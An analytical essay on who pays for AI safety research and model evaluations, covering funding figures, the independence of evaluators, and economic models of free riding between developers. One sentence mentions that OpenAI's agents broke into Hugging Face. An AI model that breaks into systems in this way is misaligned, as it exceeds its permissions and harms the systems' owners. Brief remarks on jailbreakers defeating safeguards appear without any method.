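A developer that defends a release on grounds of marginal risk relies on evidence about earlier models, and others may have paid for some of that evidence. OpenAI and Meta paid for the computing to run the comparison models, but they could download most of those models for free and test them with suites that others had written, such as Cybench. OpenAI's study also produced public information, at OpenAI's expense, about the biological abilities of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Thinking Machines credits OpenAI with the framework it used in its own fine-tuning study.

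The value of this comparison also depends on how well the earlier model was tested. OpenAI had already tested gpt-oss under worst-case conditions when Meta used it as a baseline, so finding that a new model is no better at hacking than gpt-oss is fairly reassuring. The same finding would mean much less if nobody had tested the older model with its safeguards removed, because both models could be too dangerous to release.

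There is a good case for relying on earlier work. If a criminal can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one will not achieve much. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that considering marginal risk is valuable because it helps to keep precautions in proportion to the danger. Comparison can also save money. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes how a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run much the same tests on the same models, because few testers publish their detailed results in a form that others can use. A small developer with a modest model could spend its budget on testing what is new about that model. Some legal rules accept comparison with a model that has already been assessed.

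*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* would reserve the most intensive testing for open releases that exceed the best closed models. It also finds that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with those already available, so developers often lack the evidence to justify less intensive testing.

The main objection is that small steps can add up. If each release may carry 5% more risk than the riskiest model already available, 15 releases at that limit would roughly double the risk, even though every developer kept to the rule. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers should not make open releases depend on comparisons with their previous ones, calling this "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

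The choice of baseline can also determine whether a release seems to add risk. On Moonshot's hacking test, K3.1 Pro did far better than its predecessor, K3, but slightly worse than DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, so the release added hacking ability only when compared with K3. Once one developer has released a model with strong hacking skills, every other developer can release a similar one and truthfully report that it is no more dangerous than what people can already download.

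A fixed limit would stop this drift if developers set it in advance and did not raise it whenever a rival released a more dangerous model. OpenAI used both approaches for gpt-oss. It asked whether an attacker could bring the model up to the High level, and separately whether the release would advance the biological abilities of open models. The first question costs more to answer because a developer has to find out how dangerous its own model can become and cannot rely on a comparison with somebody else's.

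## Who pays for safety research and evaluation today?

No reliable total exists for global spending on AI safety. Developers, philanthropic funders and governments each publish some figures, but universities and volunteers do a great deal of work that appears in no budget. The published figures cover different years and activities, and some of the same money is counted more than once, so adding them up would be misleading.

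### Developers

Developers run most of the tests they report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examined 75 public system cards, which are developers' reports on how they tested a model and what they found. It matched every evaluation to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, meaning the developer ran them.

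Outside testing was limited. The same evaluators appeared in several developers' model cards, and some received money from developers whose models they helped test. Their funding came largely from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources and was more concentrated than chance would explain.

The map includes only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it overstates the independence of any evaluator that keeps a contract with a developer private. It also makes evaluators' funding look more concentrated than it is if they don't list their smaller donors.

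The 68% is a share of evaluations, not of spending, so a quick run of a free question set may count as much as a long study of malicious fine-tuning. Developers also don't pay for everything used in an internal test, since they can use suites written by others, such as Cybench. Because the paper starts from frontier system cards, it leaves out the many open-weight models that come with only a brief model card.

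None of the leading developers appears to publish its total safety spending, but they are more open about what they give to outsiders. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab offers researchers up to $50,000 each for work on the safety of open-weight models. Suggested topics include filters that find hazardous training data, safety training that survives tampering, and better estimates of the worst a released model could do.

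The grants come as credits for Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab's service for fine-tuning models. The credits buy a useful amount of computing, since all 21,730 runs in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard study cost about $40,000. But they do not pay a salary, so somebody else has to support the researcher. The grants also probably cost the company less than their face value, since it is giving away its own service.

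In February 2026 OpenAI promised a larger gift, $7.5 million in cash, to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that the UK's AI Security Institute created, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026). Members of the Frontier Model Forum also support outside research through the Forum's AI Safety Fund.

### Philanthropic funders

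Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It funds technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding (training people and creating the organisations that a young field needs). It committed $168 million to this work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

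Only part of this money pays for testing models. The largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The totals leave out biosecurity, which Coefficient Giving reports separately. They are also distinct from the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed in 2025, which covers all its causes.

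Committed money can take years to reach its recipient. Coefficient's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress and builds tests of AI ability. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, about a third of that. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may not be trustworthy, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. The billion dollars in commitments for 2026 may therefore overstate what safety organisations can spend in that year.

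The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is a newer funder. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". The programme covers defence against engineered pandemics, computer security, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. OpenAI lists support for independent testing among the programme's aims. Zaremba does not say how much of the money will go to model safety. The Foundation also plans to spend $25 billion in the years ahead, but that figure includes work on curing diseases.

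Other funders work on a smaller scale. Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund raised $20 million in its first nine months, to September 2025, and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations, which worked on advocacy and communications as well as research.

The sums reported by funders and recipients overlap. FAR.AI, one of the four outside organisations that tested Inkling, secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main supporters included Coefficient, the science funder Schmidt Sciences and the Forum's AI Safety Fund. Adding FAR.AI's $30 million to Coefficient's $351 million would therefore probably count some of the same dollars twice.

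Philanthropic income can also be erratic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out that Redwood's tax filings show revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. Redwood drew on its reserves to keep working, and spent $2.9 million in 2024. Accounting rules may exaggerate the swing, because a charity may have to record a multi-year grant all at once. Even so, an organisation in this position has to plan its research around the decisions of very few donors.

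### Governments

The UK government plans to spend £60 million a year on its AI Security Institute from 2026/27 to 2029/30, down from £66 million in 2025/26, according to the research plans of its technology ministry, DSIT (2025). DSIT says this is enough to maintain the institute's current operations. A flat budget buys less each year as prices rise, and models may also become more expensive to test. DSIT treats its figures as a guide because it may move money between programmes.

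The institute also funds outside research through its Challenge Fund, which offers £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. This money may come out of the institute's main budget rather than add to it.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has much less money. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, including $55 million for AI work, of which $10 million was for CAISI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), an appeal to the leaders of the House committee that controls spending. The $10 million is a ceiling, because the statement that accompanied the spending bill set aside "up to" that amount, as Federal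 Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce, Justice and Science bill* shows.

In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would make CAISI permanent in law and authorise funding for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Authorisation allows Congress to fund CAISI but does not require it to. Congress has not settled its science budgets for 2027, and the temporary measure that keeps agencies running expires on 11 December (Stand Up for Science Foundation, *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*).

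In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed about 35 times as much money as CAISI could receive for the whole year. The two do different jobs, and most of Coefficient's money does not go to testing. But the gap is wide enough that a few private donors have far more influence than Congress over what American safety researchers work on.

Governments can also require companies to pay. Illinois's law SB 315, for example, makes large frontier developers hire an outside auditor every year (*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

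### Universities and volunteers

Much evaluation work has no budget of its own. The EvalEval Coalition brings together researchers from universities, companies and non-profits who study AI's wider effects. It has built a common format for recording test results so that people can compare results from different laboratories, and CAISI has adopted the format. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, gave the coalition $63,000 to build a public dashboard.

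The EvalEval Coalition counts more than 500 members, while Founders Pledge puts the number at 400. Divided among 500 members, the grant comes to $126 each. Most of the members' time must therefore be paid for by their employers or volunteered. There is no good estimate of what that time is worth.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), a study from the coalition, gives some idea of how much outsiders contribute. It covers 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 sources that appeared after release. Outsiders alone produced 211 of the later sources. Developers produced 17, and the other 20 came from developers that tested rivals' models as well as their own.

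The study covered seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. It did not cover dangerous abilities such as helping with biological weapons. The researchers scored each source on each topic: 0 for no reported evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the results. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

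Part of this gap probably comes from the way Reuel and colleagues collected their sources. They searched for outside papers on each of the seven topics and kept only peer-reviewed ones. But they included developers' reports whether or not these covered a given topic, and a report scored 0 on any topic it left out. The scores also measure how fully an organisation reported its tests, not how good the tests were.

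The averages for individual developers do not divide neatly between open and closed models:

| Developer | Bias and harm | Environmental costs | Average of all seven topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 1.13 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 2.75 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Ai2 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Mistral | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
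| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

Releasing a model's weights doesn't mean that a developer has reported tests of its social impacts. DeepSeek, which releases its weights, scored about the same as OpenAI, whose best models are closed. Mistral and Zhipu also release weights but scored below Anthropic, which does not. Ai2 publishes its data and code as well as its weights, but its reports gave few details about social impacts other than environmental ones.

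Some developers now report less than they used to. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for the most recent one in the study, and industry-wide reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people at companies and non-profits that develop models. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another called the environment "a touchy subject". A non-profit developer blamed a lack of research staff. Ten interviews are too few to show how common each reason is, but they suggest that money is only one of several obstacles.

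Outsiders cannot fill every gap, because only the developer knows how much it paid its data labellers or how much computing it used in training. Just 8% of developers' reports discussed the labour behind data and moderation, and outsiders wrote almost nothing about it. Outside researchers also concentrate on popular models from the United States and China. A little-known open-weight model may receive no outside testing, even though anyone could download and test it.

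### Who finally bears the cost?

The organisation that pays for safety work may pass the cost on. If testing becomes more expensive, the developer of a closed model can raise its prices so that customers bear some of the cost. If competition keeps prices down, the cost falls on the developer's investors. A developer that gives its weights away can't charge for them, so it has to recover the money from other products, such as hosting or fine-tuning, or ask its investors to accept the loss.

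Taxpayers fund government institutes directly, and they often pay for part of philanthropy too. If a donor deducts a $1 million gift from income taxed at 35%, the donor's tax bill falls by $350,000. The gift then costs the donor $650,000 and the public $350,000. The amount of relief depends on the country and the kind of gift. Developers usually get tax relief too, because safety spending is a business expense that reduces taxable profit.

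When a university researcher tests a model during working hours, students may be paying for the work through their fees, or the public through research grants. A volunteer who does the same work at the weekend does it unpaid. The funding figures record only who made the payment, so they leave out both where the university's money came from and the volunteer's time.

### How independent are the evaluators?

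Outside testing is valuable partly because developers have reasons to judge their own models favorably. It is less valuable if the testers depend on those same companies or on people who profit from them.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes this objection to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. The group had published an open letter saying AI companies should rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators, but Bak-Coleman argues that many of its own members don't fit that description. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up and support evaluators, and staff move between all three. The head of one member organisation, Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI and then worked at a philanthropic funder.

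The evaluation organisation METR's test for conflicts of interest is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less if all the ties were public. Bak-Coleman applies this test to the whole network and thinks the outsider would, comparing the arrangement to oil companies' investors funding the bodies that inspect oil companies. The argument is about public legitimacy as well as actual influence, so it does not depend on anyone having behaved badly.

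The ties are real, but Bak-Coleman gives no example of a funder changing an evaluator's findings. There is also some evidence that evaluators in this network will examine the companies closely. Redwood, which depends heavily on Coefficient, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Still, a funder can shape the field without changing any findings, by choosing which organisations grow and which questions they study.

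Much of the future funding that evaluators hope for also depends on the success of AI companies. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). That projection covers giving to all causes and assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock market listings. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on how highly frontier AI companies are valued.

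Safety funding today depends only partly on the value of AI companies. Coefficient Giving's current grants do not depend on AI companies' stock market listings, because its main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, made their fortune from Facebook. The OpenAI Foundation is much more exposed, because its wealth is largely its stake in OpenAI. The field as a whole may also become more dependent. Coefficient Giving is encouraging safety organisations to expand now, partly so that they can use a future wave of donations, although it admits that nobody knows how much will arrive or when. If AI shares fell sharply, evaluators that had hired in expectation of those donations might have to shrink, even if the models were as dangerous as before.

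Evaluators have recognised at least part of the problem. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Epoch AI, calls for auditors to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit. It also proposes a waiting period for people who move between a company and an auditor, in either direction, and standard contracts to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. It calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies. The paper appeared in January 2026, ten months before Bak-Coleman's essay.

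Epoch AI already follows part of this advice. It names its larger donors and clients, and it asks for full editorial control over any work it can publish. Its clients include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Epoch charges at least as much as industry consultants, to avoid subsidising its clients, and uses the profit for public research. It also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, reasoning that it will then have more money if AI advances quickly and its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, but it means that an organisation that measures AI progress gains financially when investors are optimistic about AI.

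FAR.AI says its mix of funders protects its independence. Having several funders makes it easier to refuse any one of them. It helps less if the funders are connected, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists both Coefficient and the AI companies' own fund among the main supporters.

These measures deal better with direct payments from companies than with the wider network Bak-Coleman describes. Disclosure lets readers see the ties but doesn't create new donors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support the evaluators the field needs, and proposes that the companies pay into a common fund instead.

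Developers also have influence that does not depend on money. They decide who gets early access to a closed model, so even an evaluator with independent funding would need a company's permission to test an unreleased one. They also decide which findings to feature in a system card. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers have used somewhat alarming test results to their own advantage, which exposes evaluators to suspicion of collaborating with them.

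## Does sharing weaken the incentive to do safety research?

If developers can free ride on one another's safety research, they may do less of their own. The size of this effect is hard to observe directly, so most of the argument relies on economic models.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that five developers all benefit from safety research in the same way. The results of G million dollars' worth of research are worth 4√G million dollars to each developer that has them, perhaps because it has fewer accidents and loses fewer customers. Each extra dollar of research adds less value than the one before. The first $1 million of research is worth $4 million to a developer, but $4 million of research is worth only $8 million.

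If the developers keep their results secret, each benefits only from its own spending, g, and its net gain is 4√g − g. It should keep spending as long as another dollar brings back more than a dollar. The return on another dollar is 2/√g, the derivative of 4√g, which falls to 1 when g = 4. Each developer therefore spends $4 million, and the five together spend $20 million to do the same research five times.

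If they share everything at once, each benefits from total spending, G (in millions of dollars), and another dollar returns 2/√G to any one developer. If they all kept spending $4 million, the total would be $20 million, and the last dollar would return only 2/√20, or about 45 cents, to the developer that spent it. Each would want to cut back until the total fell to $4 million. Each could contribute $0.8 million of that total, or one could pay for everything.

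Every developer now has the results of $4 million of research, as it did under secrecy. Total spending has fallen by 80%, from $20 million to $4 million, but nobody is less safe because the other $16 million paid for duplicate research. A fall in spending is therefore weak evidence that sharing has harmed safety.

But $4 million is still far too little. Research that is worth 4√G to each of five developers is worth 20√G to the group. Another dollar of spending returns 10/√G dollars to the group, which stays above $1 until G reaches 100. If the developers agreed to split a $100 million budget equally, each would pay $20 million for research worth $40 million to it.

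| In millions of dollars | Total spending | Research each can use | Value to each | Combined net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret results | 20 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Shared results, separate decisions | 4 | 4 | 8 | 36 |
| Shared results, joint decision | 100 | 100 | 40 | 100 |

Sharing makes the developers better off than secrecy does, even though they fund only a twenty-fifth of the research they would fund if they decided together. The shortfall grows with the number of developers. If there were ten, the best total would rise to $400 million, but they would still spend only $4 million if each decided separately.

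The example probably exaggerates how much duplication sharing removes. Laboratories that work in secret do not all try the same ideas, and a second team that repeats an experiment may catch a mistake in the first. The example also leaves out everyone except the developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many of the potential harms fall on third parties. If the research is worth as much to the public as to all five developers combined, the best total rises to $400 million, but the developers still spend only $20 million with secrecy and $4 million with sharing. They ignore the public's benefit either way, so secrecy would not fix this part of the problem.

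### When one developer has more at stake

If one of the five instead values the research at 6√G, perhaps because it has more customers, its return on another dollar is 3/√G, so it keeps spending until the total reaches $9 million. At that point another dollar would bring each of the others only 2/√9, or 67 cents, so they spend nothing.

The large developer spends $9 million and gets $18 million of value, a net gain of $9 million. Each of the others gets $12 million of value for free, so each gains more than the developer that did all the research. The best total for the group would be $121 million.

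The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, because each may prefer to let others bear the cost. But in a small group, one member may gain enough to act even if nobody helps. That member carries a disproportionate share of the burden, which Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) calls the "exploitation of the great by the small".

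The frontier AI industry looks more like Olson's small group than his large one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* illustrates the large group with air pollution, where one person who pollutes less makes no noticeable difference. A leading AI developer knows that it would make a noticeable difference if it stopped doing safety research. Olson's theory therefore predicts that such an industry will do some safety research, but too little.

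Group size may also matter less than Olson thought. In her work on the paradox of group size, Pamela Oliver points out that very large groups, such as women or African Americans, have produced much larger social movements than small groups. Large groups have more resources and more people who might contribute. This is consistent with the worked example, where adding developers with ordinary stakes leaves the total at $4 million. A bigger industry is more likely to include a developer with an unusually large stake, and one that valued the research at 20√G would spend $100 million by itself.

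"Exploitation" may be too strong a word for the example, since the large developer would spend $9 million and gain $9 million even if it kept its results secret. But it gains nothing by sharing them, because the others add no research of their own. Even a small cost of publishing would therefore lead it to keep them secret, unless it had some private reason to publish, such as attracting researchers. Each of the other four would then have to spend $4 million on its own research, and its net gain would drop from $12 million to $4 million.

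Publishing can put a laboratory at a disadvantage by helping a rival build more capable models. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can warn others about a dangerous capability only after seeing evidence of it. The warning helps defenders prepare, but it also hints at how far the laboratory has progressed, and a rival may respond by making its next research investment sooner. This response hurts advanced laboratories most, so they withhold reports more often, even though they may have the most to report.

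### Model providers and the firms that build on them

In the worked example, all the developers do the same kind of work, but in practice one company often trains a model and others build products on it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses this arrangement with one provider and several competing downstream firms, such as travel agencies that use the same language model to answer customers. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

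The provider first decides how much to spend on making the model safer. Each firm then negotiates a fee for using the model, decides how much safety training to add, and competes for customers. The provider's work benefits every firm, while a firm's own training benefits only that firm. The amount each firm adds is:

k = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

Here k_m is the overall level of safety training that the firm finds worth paying for, and n is the amount of safety data the provider has used. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the provider's general data carries over to the firm's particular task.

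Suppose a travel agency wants 100 units of safety training. If the provider's work is worth 60 units to the agency, the agency adds 40. If the provider raises its contribution to 80, the agency cuts its own to 20. The agency is free riding on the provider, but its product is no less safe. If the provider supplies 120 units, the agency adds nothing and ends up with a safer product than it would have paid for on its own.

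The provider has a weaker incentive to invest in safety. In the main version of the model, the provider bears none of the cost of accidents, so it invests only because firms will pay more for a safer AI model. Bargaining gives it only part of the extra value it creates, and the firms keep the rest. Tsoy describes the result as a collective-action problem. Together, the firms might be willing to pay for more safety work, but each negotiates its own fee, so the provider never receives a joint offer.

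This loss can be large. When the firms pay a flat subscription, the provider captures half of the surplus, and ρ is one half, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider will use only about a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's total profit, if the firms still add some training of their own.

Competition, by contrast, strengthens downstream firms' incentive to invest in safety. A travel agency with a more reliable chatbot can take customers from its rivals, so firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profits. But stronger competition can also reduce those profits, leaving firms less reason to invest.

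Tsoy discusses open-weight models only briefly, as an alternative that firms could use if they rejected the provider's offer. This option forces the provider to lower its fees but does not change how much it invests in safety. A firm that actually uses the open-weight model generally ends up with less safety training in total, because it does not benefit from a provider's continuing investment.

What happens when a provider gives away its own weights is a separate question. The answer below is an inference from the model's equations and not one of Tsoy's results. If the provider can't charge a fee, safety work earns it nothing, and it does no more than the minimum. The effect then depends on who was doing the work before:

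- If the provider had supplied 60 of the 100 units that each firm wanted, the firms make up the difference. Their products are as safe as before, but ten firms that used to add 400 units between them now have to add nearly 1,000, much of it repeated work.
- If the provider had supplied 120 units, the firms replace only the first 100, and every product becomes less safe.

In the first case, free weights move the cost of safety from the provider to the firms and multiply it. The firms no longer pay the fee, so they may still be better off. Real developers of open-weight models can earn money from hosting or fine-tuning, which restores some of the incentive that the fee provided.

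Tsoy excludes catastrophes and analyzes only lower-impact errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, which become steadily rarer with more training data. A travel agency has a good commercial reason to stop its chatbot from misleading customers, but little reason to pay for removing the chatbot's knowledge of dangerous viruses, since an attack with a virus would not be traced to its booking service. If a provider stopped doing safety work on catastrophic risks, firms probably would not replace it.

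### Spillovers and upfront costs

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, argues that competing developers should be expected to do too little safety research, partly because rivals can use the results. Economists consistently find that such spillovers are more common for intangible assets, such as algorithms, than for tangible ones, and most AI safety research is intangible.

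The second reason is that a developer has to pay for research before it sells anything, and the cost is about the same however many customers it has. Suppose a $10 million project would save a developer $1 in accident costs per customer. A developer with 20 million customers would save $20 million and go ahead. If four developers split those customers equally, each would save only $5 million and none would start, although the total savings from sharing the results would still be $20 million. This can happen even if no developer copies another's research. Sharing would help here if the four could agree to split the cost.

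Trout expects some kinds of safety research to suffer more than others. Firms have extensively refined reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for training a model on people's judgements of its answers, and such improvements are useful in their next product. Shortages are more likely in exploratory work, such as finding ways to build AI systems with mathematically provable safety guarantees. Such work may take years, may fail, and would probably help rivals as much as the firm that paid for it.

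Safety can also attract customers. A developer that stopped its models from making up facts would win customers from its competitors, so it has a strong reason to try. Economists call this effect business stealing, and it can even lead firms to invest more than is best for society. Spillovers weaken the incentive, since a firm cannot win customers with an improvement that its rivals have already copied. The incentive also offers little protection against rare catastrophes, because customers seldom choose a product for reducing a remote danger to other people.

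The evidence from other industries is thin. Trout cites a 1980s study, which found that industries with fewer, larger firms spent more on pollution control. That finding fits the argument about upfront costs, but later work contradicted it.

For AI, Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers said that safety research should have a higher priority. He also cites reports that companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. These are signs that developers do too little, but they do not show that sharing is the reason. A company in a hurry to beat its rivals would rush its tests even if it published no safety research. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes private incentives to develop robust safeguards for frontier open-weight models as "currently limited". This judgement also does not separate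 the effect of spillovers from that of competition.

Firms can also free ride on one another's reputation. Customers often know more about an industry than about any single firm, so a careless developer benefits from the reputation of careful ones, and an accident at one company can hurt them all. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators came to see themselves as "hostages of each other". But when the plant's owner sued the manufacturer and damaging information about both began to come out, other operators pressed them to settle. A shared reputation can therefore give firms a reason to hide what went wrong as well as a reason to improve safety.

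Trout's employer sells AI insurance, and the article recommends compulsory insurance as one remedy. The company did not fund the research, and the argument about spillovers is standard and does not depend on the remedy.

### Can outside scrutiny make up for it?

Openness can also bring in safety work that the developer would never have paid for. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, divide the total capacity to oversee a model into two parts:

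Total oversight = the firm's own oversight + Ω × public oversight

Public oversight is the oversight capacity of everyone outside the firm, and Ω, between 0 and 1, is the share of that capacity that can usefully be applied to the model. Open weights raise Ω because outsiders can run their own attacks on the model, study its internals, and repeat one another's tests. Open weights also lead people to use the model in more industries, languages and legal systems, which reveals problems that would not have appeared in the developer's own products.

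This answers the free-riding worry only if the firm cuts its own oversight by less than the rise in Ω multiplied by public oversight. Otherwise, openness does not increase total oversight. The formula does not model how the firm responds. Suppose the firm has 10 units of oversight, the public has 40, and opening the weights raises Ω from 0.1 to 0.5. The total rises from 14 to 30 if the firm cuts nothing, and would still be 20 if the firm stopped all its own work. But if the public had only 5 units to offer for this model, the total would rise from 10.5 to 12.5, and a cut of more than 2 units would leave less oversight than before.

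Popular models are more likely to pass this test than obscure ones, which attract few outside researchers. Outside researchers can also free ride on one another.

Catalini and colleagues recognise this problem elsewhere in the same paper. When a company carefully checks the work of its AI agents, it produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that other companies can use. The company pays the full cost of checking but bears only a fraction of the losses that checking would prevent, so it checks too little. As that fraction approaches zero, so does the amount of checking. The paper therefore supports both sides of the argument, because openness lets more people check a model, but each of them may still leave the checking to somebody else.

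They call the net effect of openness on security an empirical question, but they expect it to be favourable because most users act in good faith. That reasoning works better for frequent, minor problems than for rare disasters, because a single attacker can do a great deal of harm however many honest users there are.

They also argue that closed models offer little extra protection, since people have easily bypassed their safeguards. Their main example is the work of one well-known jailbreaker, which shows that skilled people can defeat safeguards, but not how often ordinary criminals do. Outside scrutiny also does less to repair an open-weight model than a closed one, because the developer cannot correct copies that people have already downloaded.

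### What if laboratories shared everything?

The most optimistic result about sharing concerns research into making models more capable. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) studies laboratories racing through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Faster progress increases the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the value of every laboratory.

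Two things make the laboratories go faster than they would if they decided together. Each wants to arrive first and win a commercial prize, and each counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. A laboratory will therefore accept another month of delay only if the month reduces the danger by at least:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Gan uses three laboratories (N = 3) and a monthly discount rate (r) of 0.25%, which measures how much they prefer earlier rewards. κ, which measures how much arriving early improves the chance of winning, is 0.075, and π, the prize's share of the industry's total value, is one half. With these values, laboratories deciding separately would accept the delay only for a reduction of 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If they decided together, they would accept it for a reduction of 0.25%.

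Suppose instead that every laboratory published its capability findings at once. None could get ahead, so rushing would not help any of them win the prize. Each laboratory's research would also advance all of them equally, so each would take account of the whole danger. Without these two reasons to rush, the laboratories would slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. In Gan's calibration, the takeoff period lasts 69 months at that pace, compared with 18 months in a race, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts, because the main inputs are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

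Real releases fall short of this ideal. Gan notes that they come after a delay, that laboratories keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. Open-weight releases usually fall further short because they often leave out the data and methods behind the model.

More importantly for free riding, Gan assumes that every laboratory spends 5% of its computing power on safety research, whatever its rivals do or publish. The result therefore shows that sharing capability research could slow a race, but not whether sharing safety research would lead laboratories to do less of it. Letting the laboratories choose how much to spend would not settle this. Serving customers earns them nothing in the model, so they would move the computing power used for it into safety research, whereas a real company would lose revenue by doing so.

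*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a paper on when two competing firms can hold back without government intervention, has the same limitation. Its safety benchmark, which could represent the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed rate that neither firm controls.

Gan's figures allow a rough estimate of how much free riding could matter, though Gan does not use them this way. If every laboratory cut its safety share from 5% to 1.25%, safety knowledge would grow at three-quarters of its normal rate. In Gan's model, that slowdown raises the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 89% if the laboratories are racing, but only from 5.8% to 7.4% if they move at the coordinated pace. Gan attributes the slowdown to less productive research, but free riding should have nearly the same effect.

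### What data would decide between the models?

The most useful figures would be each developer's safety spending over time, divided into exploratory research, improvements to existing methods, and testing. None of the leading developers appears to publish even the total.

If the worked example is a good guide, a developer is likely to spend less on a topic after a rival publishes good results on it, and a few developers with large stakes are likely to produce most of the shared research. Researchers would also need to measure how safe the models are to tell whether a fall in spending reflects less duplication or less useful work. If Trout is right, exploratory research is likely to shrink most, while spending on methods that improve the next product falls little, if at all.

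Researchers could test Tsoy's model by comparing firms that build similar products on paid models and on free ones. If Tsoy is right, firms using free weights will do more safety training themselves, and the developers of those weights will do less. If the finished products are equally safe, free weights have shifted the cost of safety training without reducing safety. To test the oversight formula, researchers could count the serious flaws that outsiders find in open-weight and comparable closed models, and check how many get fixed. They would also need to know whether a developer reduces its own testing once outsiders start to help.

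Gan's result is harder to test because today's leading laboratories do not publish their capability findings promptly. They were more open in the days of GPT-2, but there was much less money to be made then.

Counting safety papers or free tools would be easier than measuring spending, but the count could be misleading. Alibaba has released Qwen3Guard, a set of safety filters, alongside its open-weight models, so a developer will sometimes contribute something its rivals can use. But we can't tell from the release how much Alibaba would have spent if nobody else could use the filters. A laboratory that stops publishing may also be doing just as much safety research in private.

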